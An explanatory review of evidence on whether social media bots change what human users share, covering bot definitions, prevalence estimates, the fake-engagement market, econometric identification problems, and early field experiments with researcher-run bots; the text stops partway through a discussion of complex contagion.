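# Do bots change what people share? Evidence on the social influence of automated accounts on human users

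## What bots are and how they could change what people share

A social media bot is an account run by software, which may write or choose posts, repost other people's messages, like posts or follow other users. Bots are nearly as old as the platforms they work on. Reddit opened in June 2005, and *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026) traces a bot account there to December of that year. Political concern about bots came a little later. *The Rise of Social Bots* (Ferrara, Varol and colleagues, 2015) describes how, during the 2010 US midterm elections, bots on Twitter supported some candidates and smeared others with thousands of tweets that linked to fake news sites.

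Since then, many studies have examined whether such accounts change what human users share. Most of them cover Twitter (X since 2023) between 2014 and 2021, when researchers could collect tweets cheaply and most bots followed fixed scripts. LLM-driven bots, which generate text with a large language model like those behind ChatGPT, are newer, and there is less evidence about them.

### Bots, trolls and coordinated accounts

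Researchers have never agreed on what counts as a bot. Ferrara and colleagues defined a social bot as an algorithm that produces content and interacts with people while trying to imitate them, which makes disguise part of the definition. Ng and Carley (2025), in *What is a Social Media Bot*, compared two dozen academic and industry definitions, objected that many of them assume malice, and proposed one based on automation alone. Their definition is better suited to studying influence, because an account openly identified as a bot can still change what people see.

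Reddit's AutoModerator is the clearest example of an openly labelled bot. Moderators set the rules it enforces under its own name, and it has posted more than 600 million comments since July 2015. Sun and colleagues studied 3,389 Reddit bots, most of them long-lived and helpful. They built the list from accounts that users had rated "good bot" or "bad bot", and they expect it to miss covert bots, which often disappear before they collect enough votes. Open labels were rare on Twitter. In a study published in 2018, Pew Research Center searched 140,545 accounts for words that identify a bot and found them in 636.

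Some bots are disguised as people. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) mentions a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations. LLM-driven bots can also operate openly. INFORMS's *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025) describes CommentRobot, which writes comments under users' posts on the Chinese platform Weibo.

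A troll account is run by a person, often a paid one, who pretends to be someone else. The standard example is Russia's Internet Research Agency, whose employees posed as American voters. Everyday usage is looser. *Behind the Screen* (Oprea, Pașnicu and colleagues, 2025) cites a definition under which a troll is anyone who posts to provoke, and Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* (2026) calls the same network a bot farm in the headline and a troll farm further down.

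Coordinated accounts act together to push the same content, and they may be bots, people or a mixture. *Information Pathways in Online Science Communication* (2026) covers coordinated accounts that tweeted about COVID-19. Their scores on Botometer, a program that estimates how likely an account is to be automated, looked similar to those of uncoordinated accounts. Many of the high-scoring accounts were openly automated accounts that post new scientific papers.

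People can also behave like bots without using any software. During Romania's campaign for the 2024 European election, Oprea and colleagues found Facebook posts on which up to 45% of the shares came from accounts that had shared the same post at least four times. Some of those accounts may be fake, but the researchers note that others may belong to devoted supporters.

### Number, reach and effect

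Sharing means reposting a message, or writing a post that passes on its content, link or hashtag. Liking a post and following an account are separate acts, and a bot could affect one of the three without affecting the others. A peer effect is a change in one user's behaviour caused by the behaviour of surrounding accounts. For example, a man who follows a dozen nationalist accounts, half of them bots, and reposts nationalist slogans shows no peer effect if he was posting the same slogans before the bots arrived.

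Public debate tends to merge three questions: how many bots there are, how far their content travels, and whether people behave differently because of them. The answer to one doesn't necessarily settle the others. For example, a single bot quoted by a senator can reach more people than a thousand bots that repost only one another.

Some of the best-known figures in the field show how easily the number of bots, their output, their reach and their influence can be confused. Rodič (2025), in *Social Media Bot Detection Research*, reviews work by Shao and colleagues on Twitter between May 2016 and March 2017. Shao's team classified 6% of a sample of accounts that had posted low-credibility articles as bots, and those bots sent 31% of the tweets that linked to such articles. The 31% is closer to a measure of reach than the 6% is, but it still measures output, because it counts a tweet that nobody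 sees the same as one that a million people see. Neither figure shows whether any human reposted an article they would otherwise have ignored. Rodič nonetheless concludes that bots are probably the most powerful technological tool for manipulating public opinion, a claim about behaviour that relies heavily on evidence about numbers and output.

### Four routes from a bot to a human share

The simplest way a bot can change what people share is by posting something that a person sees and passes on. In 2026, X reported a network of 200,000 accounts that it suspected of being Chinese and inauthentic. About 200 of them posted text and AI-generated cartoons that blamed data centers for rising household electricity bills. A reader who already resented their bill might well repost such a cartoon, but Engadget's story gives no figure for how many people did.

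Bots can also influence people without writing anything, by inflating the counts of likes, reposts and followers that platforms display beside posts and profiles. People take those counts as a sign of what others think. Ferrara and colleagues saw a new danger in bots' ability to make a claim falsely appear popular and widely endorsed, whether or not it is accurate. Several prominent politicians have been accused of buying followers. If bots make a politician's post look popular, a user may share it for that reason without having read anything a bot wrote.

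A third possibility is that bots influence what people see. Platforms decide what to show, and what to list as trending, partly by how much activity a post or hashtag attracts, and bots can add to that activity. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led Cambridge's research on the market for fake accounts, says operators can use bots to stir up controversy and "game the algorithms". *The Foundations of Cyber Social Agents* (Ng, 2026) describes accounts that worked together to hijack trending hashtags. Both describe what operators try to do without measuring how much extra audience they gain. A stock market case suggests that bot activity can mislead automated systems. According to Ferrara and colleagues, bots staged a discussion of a tech company named Cynk in 2014, trading programs responded by buying, and the company's value rose 200-fold to $5 billion before trading stopped. Social media feeds differ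 from stock exchanges, but their ranking software also has to infer interest from activity.

The last route is through people with large audiences who see a bot's post and pass it on. One bot in Shao's data mentioned @realDonaldTrump 19 times, always with the same false claim about millions of votes by illegal immigrants. More generally, accounts that looked automated tended to mention users with many followers. One share by such a user would reach more people than thousands of posts that almost no one sees. Counting these attempts doesn't show whether any of them succeeded.

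These routes leave different traces, which affects how researchers can test them. Direct exposure puts a bot's post in a person's timeline, where a researcher can in principle find it. With inflated counts, ranking and human intermediaries, the person who shares may never have encountered a bot, so comparing users who did and did not interact with bots would miss the effect. Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) point out in *Human-machine social systems* that merely suspecting machines are present can also change how people act, even without any contact. A user who thinks bots are behind a hashtag may refuse to pass it on, in which case the bots have reduced human sharing.

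### Estimates of how many accounts and posts are automated

Published figures for bots on Twitter range from 0.05% to more than half, mostly because they count different things. Twitter reported that false or spam accounts made up less than 5% of its "monetizable" daily users, roughly those it could show advertising to, according to *Where Has the Foreign Signal Gone* (2026). Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017) estimated in *Online Human-Bot Interactions* that 9% to 15% of active accounts were bots. They counted automation of any sort and used a different base of accounts, so the two estimates do not really contradict each other.

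Estimates rise when researchers look only at accounts that discuss a particular subject. Ng and Carley ran a classifier named BotHunter on about 200 million Twitter users in seven sets of tweets, mostly from 2018 to 2021, on subjects that included elections, the coronavirus and two superhero films. Bots made up about 20% of users on average, with figures ranging from 15.7% to 43.9%. Ng and Carley attribute the highest figure to the 2020 US election, and without it the average falls to about 18%. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026) reports that among Twitter accounts that endorsed cancer misinformation, bots were on average 48.5% of users and accounted for 59.1% of activity.

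Those last two numbers are averages because the result depends on the cutoff the analyst chooses. Botometer gave each account a score from 1 (probably human) to 5 (probably a bot), and earlier studies had set the cutoff anywhere from 2.5 to 4. Cutoffs for BotHunter also vary, and Ng lists studies that used 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. A lower cutoff labels more of the same accounts as bots. Classifiers also make mistakes at any cutoff, and they can only score accounts that are still available. A third of the accounts in the cancer study got no score, mainly because Twitter had suspended them or they no longer existed.

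Bots' share of posts is usually larger than their share of accounts, since they post more. In one labelled dataset that *Where Has the Foreign Signal Gone* draws on, bots averaged 305 tweets each and humans 231. Pew Research Center's *Bots in the Twittersphere* (2018) estimated that automated accounts posted about two-thirds of tweeted links to popular websites, which people often misquote as two-thirds of tweets. At the other extreme, The Decoder's *Study finds X accounts with AI-generated photos* reports that 7,723 of nearly 15 million X accounts, or 0.052%, had an AI-generated profile picture. That figure can't show how many accounts are bots, since plenty of them use a stolen photo or none. Bots are also said to produce half of all internet traffic (51% in 2024, in figures that Oprea and colleagues cite), but that total includes search-engine crawlers and other programs that never post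 on social media.

Researchers cannot simply rerun the older estimates for 2026, because Botometer stopped operating when Twitter changed its data access terms on May 31, 2023.

### What fake engagement costs

Every year or so since 2019, the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Riga, has bought fake engagement to see how platforms respond. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest round, in which the centre bought engagement for 126 non-political posts on seven platforms between September and November 2025. It identified 30,011 fake accounts behind the likes, comments, shares and views it received. Ten euros bought 156,000 views on X.

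Platforms have become better at removing the accounts that produce fake engagement. Five weeks after the purchase, they had removed 50.4% of the accounts on average, compared with 13% in 2024. But the fake engagement can remain after the accounts are gone and keep making the buyer look popular. The Russian network VKontakte removed 96% of the accounts, yet 70% of the purchased engagement was still displayed after four weeks. On X, 43% remained, and on Bluesky, all of it did.

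New accounts are cheap as well. Most platforms ask a new user to enter a code sent by text message, and vendors with banks of SIM cards sell those codes in bulk. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, introduced a Cambridge index that tracks the price of codes for more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, a code cost on average $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.26 in the United States, but $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price rose by 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. The Cambridge researchers suspect that demand from influence operations raised these prices. They found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can easily be used in another.

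Low prices show that supply is plentiful, but they are weak evidence of what the buyer gets, because a purchased view raises the view count and may not come from a person.

The spread of LLM-driven bots is harder to estimate, because researchers only have data on individual networks that were caught. Cyabra, a company that sells detection of fake accounts, contributed an analysis to the NATO centre's 2026 study. It found that older amplifier bots mostly interacted with one another, while newer ones use generated text to leave short, relevant comments under posts by journalists and influencers, where real readers already are. Of the 3,622 profiles Cyabra examined after Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025, it judged 22% inauthentic. That figure relies on the company's own system and covers one heated subject over a short period, so it can't be generalized to social media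 as a whole.

The tools for running bots are widely available. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues built a pipeline in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model then more than a year old, wrote posts from prompts in a spreadsheet and a commercial service published them on all the platforms in the test. After the initial setup, no one had to intervene.

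## Why influence is hard to measure

Suppose researchers find that Twitter users who came into contact with bots shared nationalist posts almost twice as often as users who did not. The bots may have caused the difference, but the figures would be the same if the bots had no effect and had mostly reached people who already liked nationalist posts.

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 users, half are predisposed to share nationalist posts. In a given week, 20% of the predisposed users share such posts, compared with 5% of the rest. Bots reach 60% of the predisposed users and 10% of the rest, but change nobody's behaviour.

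| Group | Users | Users who share | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predisposed, exposed to bots | 3,000 | 600 | 20% |
| Predisposed, not exposed | 2,000 | 400 | 20% |
| Others, exposed to bots | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| Others, not exposed | 4,500 | 225 | 5% |
| All exposed users | 3,500 | 625 | 17.9% |
| All unexposed users | 6,500 | 625 | 9.6% |

The gap of 8.2 percentage points arises entirely because about 86% of the exposed users are predisposed, compared with 31% of the unexposed. Within each half, predisposed or not, exposure makes no difference.

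Collecting more data would not help, because with ten million users the researchers would find the same gap, only with more certainty. The economist Charles Manski, in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006), distinguishes statistical problems, which shrink as samples grow, from identification problems, which remain even with unlimited data. Here, the data don't show how many of the exposed users would have shared without the bots. It could be none or all of them, so from the data alone, the effect on exposed users could be anywhere between −82.1 and +17.9 points. Any narrower answer needs assumptions, and stronger assumptions make the answer less credible.

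Bots can reach predisposed people in two ways. Operators may target them, or the people may follow the bots themselves, which is homophily. For example, a nationalist follows accounts that post nationalist content, and some of them happen to be automated. This requires no strategy from the operator.

If researchers knew which users were already inclined to share something, they could compare similar users and see when a bot had no effect, but they usually don't know. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, proved that when an unrecorded trait affects both whom people connect with and how they behave, observation alone cannot separate influence from homophily, the tendency to connect with similar people. In their example, Ian and his friend Joey might both jump off a bridge because Joey inspired Ian, because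 they became friends through a shared love of thrills, or because the bridge is collapsing.

The proof also applies to bots. A user who follows a nationalist bot probably has nationalist leanings, and those leanings also predict what the user will share next week. Following the bot therefore predicts sharing even if its posts have no effect. Adjusting for the user's earlier posts does not remove the problem, because those posts reveal the leanings only partly, and the leanings continue to affect new posts. Researchers can avoid this problem by recording either every trait that affects sharing or every trait that determines who connects with whom. The second could be easier for bots in principle, because an operator may choose targets using only a few traits, but operators rarely publish their targeting rules.

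### The reflection problem

A user's surroundings also contain people, who react to the user as the user reacts to them. Economists describe this with the linear-in-means model, in which a person's behaviour depends on the average behaviour of a group. In the form that Zenou (2026), in *Peer vs. Network Effects*, gives it, for a single group:

yᵢ = α + φȳ + δx̄ + γxᵢ + εᵢ

- yᵢ is the outcome for user i, such as the number of nationalist posts the user shares in a week.
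- ȳ is the average of that outcome across the group.
- xᵢ is a trait of the user, such as the strength of their nationalist views, and x̄ is its group average.
- α is a baseline that applies to everyone.
- γ is the effect of the user's own trait.
- δ is the effect of the group's traits, apart from anything the group shares.
- φ is the effect of the group's sharing on the user's sharing. It is the peer effect that researchers want to know.
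- εᵢ stands for everything else that affects the user, and averages zero.

The trouble is that ȳ includes the behaviour that the model is meant to explain. Averaging both sides of the equation over the group gives

ȳ = α + φȳ + (δ + γ)x̄

and, as long as φ is below 1, solving for ȳ gives

ȳ = [α + (δ + γ)x̄] / (1 − φ)

So the group's average sharing is just a rescaled version of its average trait. Putting this back into the first equation yields

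yᵢ = α/(1 − φ) + [(γφ + δ)/(1 − φ)]x̄ + γxᵢ + εᵢ

Even with perfect data on many groups, researchers can estimate only three numbers from this equation: the constant, the coefficient on x̄ and the coefficient on xᵢ. They need four, α, φ, δ and γ, and many combinations fit equally well. Suppose the estimates are 1, 0.2 and 0.2. They fit if φ is 0.5, δ is 0 and α is 0.5, which means users respond strongly to what others share. They fit just as well if φ is 0, δ is 0.2 and α is 1, which means nobody responds to others' sharing. Stopping the most active members from sharing would reduce sharing by the rest of the group in the first case but have no effect on it in the second.

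Manski (1991) called this the reflection problem in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*. In a later lecture, he compared it to watching a person and their mirror image move almost simultaneously. Someone who knew nothing about optics could watch for years without learning whether the image moves the person, the person moves the image, or something else moves both.

Manski also showed that researchers cannot tell from behaviour alone which group matters to a person. On Twitter, the candidates include the accounts a user follows, the accounts that follow back and whatever the ranking software puts in the feed.

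### Adding a scripted bot

A bot that follows a fixed script is a simpler kind of peer, because it posts the same things whatever the user does. To allow for it, let bᵢ be the number of bot posts that appear in front of user i, and let β be the effect of each one:

yᵢ = α + φȳ + δx̄ + γxᵢ + βbᵢ + εᵢ

Here ȳ covers only the human members of the group. The bot can affect the user and the user cannot affect the bot, so there is no reflection between them. Repeating the algebra confirms it:

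yᵢ = α/(1 − φ) + [(γφ + δ)/(1 − φ)]x̄ + γxᵢ + βbᵢ + [φβ/(1 − φ)]b̄ + εᵢ

β now stands alone as the coefficient on the user's own exposure, so researchers can estimate it even though φ and δ remain tangled in the coefficient on x̄. The group's average exposure, b̄, even offers a way to untangle them. Dividing its coefficient by β gives φ/(1 − φ), and so the human peer effect, provided that a friend's exposure to bots matters to a user only through what the friend then shares.

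All of this requires bᵢ to be unrelated to εᵢ, and targeting and homophily break that condition. In the example of the 10,000 users, bots reach predisposed users six times as often as others, and predisposition is part of εᵢ if it isn't measured. A regression would then count sharing that would have happened anyway as an effect of the bots.

Some bots also respond to people. In *Social media, sentiment and public opinions*, Gorodnichenko, Pham and Talavera (2021) studied tweets about the Brexit referendum and the 2016 US presidential election. Their analysis assumes that humans can respond to bots within the same ten minutes but bots cannot respond to humans that quickly. To check this, they looked at tweets from June 11, 2016, when England played Russia and Wales played Slovakia at football. During the matches, the number of Brexit tweets by humans fell sharply, while the number by bots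 barely changed.

That supports the assumption only for one afternoon and for accounts that the economists labelled as bots using their own rules. Those rules picked out accounts that tweeted heavily, repeated themselves or posted a lot between midnight and six, which are the accounts least likely to pause for a match. The rules might have missed quieter bots that reply to people. Some bots only react to posts. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022) describes one with about 1,000 followers that reposted tweets containing #GreenEnergy. Newer bots that generate comments under people's posts also react, so the reflection problem applies to them.

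### Timing and hidden exposure

A reactive bot can seem to influence people when it is only responding to them. If people become interested in green energy on Monday morning, a bot like the #GreenEnergy one reposts more on Monday afternoon, and the interest continues into Tuesday. Researchers will then find that Monday's bot posts predict Tuesday's human posts, even if the bot had no effect on them. Scripted bots can create the same false impression when their operators pick topics that are already becoming popular. Researchers who tracked individual users have also seen posting increase before a user's first contact with a suspected bot, so the contact can't have caused that increase.

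Outside events can move people and bots together without either affecting the other. Gorodnichenko and colleagues saw human tweets about Brexit surge on June 23 and 24, 2016, the day of the vote and the day after, and bots became more active too, though by much less. They compared ten-minute intervals and adjusted for the usual pattern of each hour of the week. This removes slow changes such as the build-up to a vote, but not the effect of a breaking story that sets off people and bots within the same ten minutes. They acknowledge that their data cannot establish causal effects.

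Researchers outside the platforms usually have records of who follows whom and who reposted what, but not of what appeared on anyone's screen. A user may follow a bot but scroll past its posts, or see a bot's post through a platform recommendation without following it. Inferring exposure from follows therefore misclassifies some users, which can make a real effect look smaller. Suppose bots reach 3,500 of 10,000 users and raise their sharing rate by 10 percentage points, but researchers detect only a random half of the exposed users. The other 1,750 are counted in the comparison group, where they make up 21% of the total, and the measured effect falls to 7.9 points.

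Counting users as exposed only if they interacted with a bot introduces a different error. Anyone who reposted a bot has, by definition, shared something. If researchers treat that repost as proof of exposure and then ask whether exposed users share more, the exposed group can appear to share more even if bots don't increase sharing.

### Spillovers between users

On a social network, exposure to a bot's message often spreads beyond the users the bot reaches directly, because users who repost the message show it to followers the bot never reached. Comparing exposed with unexposed users assumes that this doesn't happen.

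When friends influence each other, comparing those who saw a bot's posts with those who didn't can understate the bot's effect. In an example with two friends, A sees the bot's posts and B doesn't, and each shares half a post more for every extra post the other shares (φ = 0.5). The bot's direct effect on A is three extra posts. A and B then respond to each other until A settles at four extra posts and B at two. The difference between them is two posts, but the bot has produced six in total. If both had seen the bot's posts, each would have shared six extra posts, double the direct effect. Zenou calls this amplification the social multiplier.

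With inflated like counts or trending lists, which reach the comparison group too, the measured difference could even be zero.

### Errors in deciding which accounts are bots

All of these comparisons also depend on knowing which accounts are bots, and even a seemingly accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. If 500 of 10,000 accounts are bots, a classifier that catches 80% of bots and correctly clears 90% of humans will flag 400 bots and 950 humans. Only about 30% of the flagged accounts would be bots, and a researcher who counted flags would report that 13.5% of accounts were automated, when the true figure is 5%.

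The share of flagged accounts that are bots depends heavily on how common bots are. With the same classifier, two-thirds of flagged accounts would be bots if bots made up 20% of all accounts, but only 7.5% would be if they made up 1%. Researchers seldom know how common bots are, since that is often what they want to find out.

People who post very often are especially likely to look automated. MPR News' *Crackdown on 'bots' sweeps up people who tweet often* describes Nina Tomasieski, a 70-year-old grandmother in Tennessee who spent up to 14 hours a day tweeting in support of Donald Trump in 2018. She belonged to about ten private groups, each with around 50 members who reposted one another's messages. Twitter repeatedly flagged her and users like her, and suspended or froze their accounts. Gorodnichenko and colleagues treated an account as a potential bot if it posted ten or more tweets on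 the subject in a day. They consider their rules cautious and note that the rules classified Trump's account as human, but Tomasieski would easily have met the ten-tweet criterion.

The argument over misclassified accounts has centred on Botometer, for years the standard way to identify bots on Twitter. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested it on 4,134 accounts in two languages, taken from three sets of verified bots and two sets of verified humans, in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*. They concluded that most studies that relied on Botometer would unknowingly count many humans as bots and many bots as humans.

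Gallwitz and Kreil ran Botometer, a bot-detection tool, on the accounts of members of the US Congress in April 2018, and it labelled 47% of them as bots at the usual cutoff. A year later the figure was 0.4%, and they suspect that the developers had added those accounts to the training data as examples of humans. In May 2019 the tool still flagged 12% of the Nobel laureates they tested and 36% of the staff of the German news agency dpa. It also classified 61% of the accounts in a collection of known bots as human. They argued that using such scores to count bots is circular, because choosing a cutoff amounts to assuming how common bots are.

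Gallwitz and Kreil then checked accounts that researchers had counted as bots in a published study of tweets about vaccines. They selected 132 at regular intervals from the study's shared list of nearly 198,000 accounts. Eleven no longer existed. Of the other 121, they judged that people ran 116, many of them doctors and academics, and that five were harmless bots. Two of the supposed vaccine bots had reposted an appeal for a blood donor for a sick dog, which mentioned vaccinations.

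In their other test, Gallwitz and Kreil looked at followers of German political parties. Keller and Klinger had estimated that 9.9% of these followers were bots during the 2017 election campaign. Using the same cutoff in May 2019, Gallwitz and Kreil got 51.8%. They examined 109 of the flagged accounts by hand and found no bots. More than a fifth had tweeted only once.

Cresci and colleagues (2023), who include two of Botometer's developers, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, responded in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*. They object that Gallwitz and Kreil did not reproduce the German study, because they used a different version of the model on a different set of accounts. They also say that Gallwitz and Kreil ignored suspended accounts, inspected only 0.04% of their own list, and counted automatic news feeds and people who cross-posted through apps as human, although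 Botometer's definition of a bot covers partial automation. Cresci and colleagues add that teams often use software to run the accounts of people such as members of Congress and Nobel laureates, which makes those accounts a poor test of how the tool performs on ordinary users.

The objection about definitions is fair, and so is the point about the different model, which may explain the jump from 9.9% to 51.8%. The 0.04% matters less than it seems because, if even 5% of the flagged accounts had been bots, a sample of 109 accounts spread evenly across the list would have had less than a 1% chance of including none of them. Suspended accounts don't resolve the problem with the vaccine study either, because even if all 11 missing accounts had been bots, they and the five harmless ones would make up only 12% of the 132.

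Gallwitz and Kreil overstated the opposite case when they wrote that they had yet to see a credible example of a malicious social bot. Investigators have since documented some, including the network of 1,140 AI-driven accounts on X. The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Cresci and colleagues accept that every detection method has an error margin, that detectors trained on labelled examples transfer poorly to new kinds of bot, and that researchers should always check some results by hand.

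Wrongly flagging humans as bots can make an estimate of bot influence too low or too high. Suppose that contact with a real bot raises sharing by 10 points, contact with a wrongly flagged human has no effect, and 30% of the flagged accounts that users meet are bots. The estimated effect of contact with a flagged account is then about 3 points. But the flagged humans may be people like Tomasieski, who had roughly 51,000 followers. If those followers respond to her, or simply hold similar views, the study will count human influence or homophily as bot influence.

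Bots that the classifier misses also distort the measured effect. They shrink it when they appear among the accounts that a supposedly unexposed user sees. When researchers count them as human users, they can inflate it, because bots repost other bots heavily and so look like unusually impressionable people. In the Brexit data of Gorodnichenko and colleagues, a bot that reposted another bot did so 11 times on average, compared with about three times for a human who reposted a bot.

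### What each remedy assumes

Random assignment addresses both targeting and homophily. If a lottery decides which of the 10,000 users see the bots, predisposed users land in both groups in about equal proportions, and if the bots have no effect, each group shares at about 12.5%. Researchers who run the bots themselves also know which accounts are automated. They still have to assume that treated users do not affect untreated ones, or assign whole communities to the same group. Some users will never see the posts meant for them, and dropping those users reintroduces selection bias, so it is safer to compare the full groups as assigned. The results are also unlikely to apply to real operators' bots unless the researchers' bots resemble them.

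A natural experiment uses an outside event, such as Twitter's mass removal of suspect accounts in 2018, in place of random assignment. The event's timing must be unrelated to trends in what users were about to share, and nothing else relevant can have changed with it. Tomasieski's case shows how the second condition can fail. If a crackdown on bots also silences enthusiastic humans, a later drop in sharing could be due to the missing humans.

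An instrumental variable changes a user's exposure and affects the user's sharing only through that exposure. Networks appear to provide one. If Ana is connected to Ben and Ben to Carla, but Ana isn't connected to Carla, then whatever affects Carla can reach Ana only through Ben. Researchers can therefore use Carla's characteristics to isolate the part of Ben's behaviour that Ana did not cause. This lets them separate φ from δ unless all or nearly all pairs of users in the network are connected.

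In *Raise your voice! Activism and peer effects in online social networks*, Martinez (2023) used an instrumental variable to study peer effects among human activists on Twitter during Argentina's debates over legalizing abortion in 2018 and 2020. She followed 5,808 users who had tweeted about abortion during both debates. On average, each had 412 mutual connections, 97 of whom had also tweeted about it. For a random 1% of each user's connections, she collected those accounts' own connections. Her instrument was the share of these second-degree connections who tweeted about abortion on a given day. She counted tweets with campaign hashtags and excluded reposts, so the results concern what people wrote.

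After adjusting only for fixed differences between users, days of debate in Congress and the popularity of users' tweets, each additional tweet by like-minded connections was associated with 0.13 more tweets from the user, and each additional tweet by opponents with 0.18 more. Using the instrumental variable raised these estimates to 0.49 and 0.42. People posted more when their opponents did, so a bot campaign might prompt more posts from the side it attacks as well as the side it supports.

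If homophily had been inflating the simpler estimates, the instrument should have lowered them, but it raised them. Martinez suggests this is partly because the instrument captures the response of a particular subset of users, and partly because it corrects a downward bias that arises when people are left out of their own peer average. The instrument could also have inflated the estimates, because it measures tweeting, and a news story can prompt Ana, Ben and Carla to tweet on the same day. Martinez adjusted for the days on which Congress debated the bill, but not for every other day in the surrounding weeks. Twitter could also have shown Carla's tweets to Ana directly. The list of connections dates from between December 2021 and February 2022, by which time the debates may have led some of these people to connect.

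Econometricians have found more general weaknesses. The survey *Peer Effects in Networks* concludes that network data generally solve the reflection problem only when no shared circumstances affect connected people. Jochmans (2020), in *Peer effects and endogenous social interactions*, notes that the usual instruments treat connections as if they were assigned rather than chosen. He proposes building each person's instrument from the network that remains after removing that person's own choices of connections. *Empirical Challenges with Peers-of-Peers Instruments in the Linear-In-Means Model* (2026) shows that the usual instruments can also fail when a network is very sparse or sufficiently dense, because they may then vary too little to predict how a person's connections behave.

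Matching, the most common approach with Twitter data, pairs each exposed user with an unexposed one who looked similar beforehand. It assumes that the recorded traits capture everything that affects both exposure and sharing. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a careful study of how an online service spread among instant messenger users that matched people on 46 characteristics. Anything those characteristics missed could still be mistaken for influence. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) adds that network datasets are very unlikely to contain enough of the right traits, and that collecting them is expensive.

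In the invented example, suppose the researchers can't observe predisposition, but have an indicator from users' profiles that is right for 80% of users in each half. They compare exposed and unexposed users separately for each value of the indicator. Among users marked as predisposed, 19.4% of the exposed share and 14.6% of the unexposed. Among the rest, the rates are 14.0% and 6.5%. Averaged over the exposed users, the gap is 5.6 percentage points, down from 8.2, and exposure caused none of it. Adjusting for the indicator has removed only about a third of the error.

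Matching users on behaviour recorded too late can make researchers underestimate the influence of bots. If bots have been active for months, a user's recent posts may already reflect their influence, and pairing exposed users with unexposed users who post similarly removes part of the effect. Researchers therefore need records from before the first exposure, but on Twitter they often cannot tell when that was.

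## Field experiments with bots run by researchers

Researchers who run their own bots can randomly assign which users encounter them, though not every team has done so. Since 2010, researchers have run experiments with bots on Twitter, Reddit and aNobii, a small social network for book lovers. Only three of these experiments measured reposts. The others measured messages, new connections, insults, survey answers or general activity, which provide only indirect evidence about sharing.

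### Bots in search of an audience

The first experiment began by accident. Aiello, Deplano and colleagues (2014), in *People are Strange when you're a Stranger*, describe a program that visited every aNobii profile it could reach about twice a month to collect data. It logged in through an empty account called lajello. In July 2010 the site changed its settings so that each visit left a trace in the visited user's private guestbook, and users started writing to lajello. By the end of the experiment in January 2012, the account had received 2,435 public messages from 1,263 people, and 211 users had connected to it. Only one user, a well-known writer, had received public messages from more people.

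The researchers stopped the visits from mid-February to September 2011. Messages almost ceased, then returned at the old pace when the visits resumed, so the visits very likely caused the attention.

On November 8, 2011, the bot lajello sent its first messages, about 3,000 suggestions to Italian users that each recommended a particular person to add as a contact. Software chose some of these people by predicting which pairs of users were likely to connect, and others were picked at random. In the next 36 hours, 361 recipients made at least one new connection, and 52% of them added the person lajello had suggested. Aiello and colleagues call this a 52% success rate, but it excludes everyone who ignored the message and added nobody. Recipients followed about 6% of all the suggestions sent.

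Even 6% may overestimate the bot's effect. Every user in the test received a message, so there was no untreated group, and the software chose pairs who might have connected anyway. The random suggestions give a better estimate, because two randomly chosen users on a site with about 180,000 accounts would almost never connect within a day and a half by themselves. About 20 of the roughly 1,200 random suggestions were followed by a connection, which was 11% of all the successes, and the bot probably caused nearly all of those 20.

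Users who had already written to lajello followed its software-chosen suggestions more often than users who had not. Aiello and colleagues conclude that an untrustworthy account can become influential if it is popular enough. But people chose whether to write to lajello, and the same pattern would appear if sociable users were both more likely to write to it and more willing to add contacts. The site's administrators suspended the account soon afterwards and deleted the suggestions, which cut the observation short.

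New accounts fared much worse on Twitter. For *Bots and Political Influence* (2016), Murthy, Powell and colleagues recruited 12 volunteers in March 2015, two months before the UK general election. The volunteers opened new accounts and tweeted during three televised political events, using each event's hashtag. The researchers connected half of the accounts to commercial software that reposted tweets containing the hashtag and, every five minutes, tried to follow up to 100 accounts that were using the hashtag.

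None of the volunteers' accounts, with or without a bot, was reposted or mentioned in conversations of between 63,000 and 99,000 tweets. The accounts with bots attracted slightly more followers, but none had more than 12. Murthy and colleagues had expected a significant difference, and they attribute the result to the lack of an established following and to their own lack of money and technical knowledge. They describe the experiment as very small.

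Since the accounts had so few followers, hardly anyone can have seen their tweets. We can therefore learn little from the result about how people react to a bot's post once they see it. The result does show that paying to automate an account doesn't by itself bring it an audience.

### Simple and complex contagion

Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues began the experiment in *Evidence of complex contagion of information in social media* (2017) by building an audience for their bots. Students at the Technical University of Denmark created 39 Twitter bots that claimed to live in the San Francisco Bay Area. Each bot followed 100 to 200 accounts a day that seemed likely to follow back, and unfollowed those that hadn't within 24 hours. Whenever a user followed one bot, the others tried to get that user to follow them too. The bots ended up with about 25,000 followers, many of whom followed several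 bots.

Between November 15 and December 2, 2014, the bots promoted eight hashtags that nobody had used on Twitter before. Most were harmless, such as #getyourflushot and #highfiveastranger, and one spread a rumour that the street artist Banksy was in San Francisco. For each hashtag, every bot posted two tweets written by the students, reposted the first four tweets about it, and then reposted 15 tweets from accounts outside the network. Because the hashtags were new, any human repost of them traces back to the bots, so the experiment shows that bots can get people to share something they would not otherwise have shared.

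The researchers wanted to know whether several bots persuade people better than one bot that repeats itself. In simple contagion, each exposure has the same independent chance of success, as with a virus. In complex contagion, the chance depends on how many different sources a person has heard from, and in the version they tested, it stays low until that number nears a threshold.

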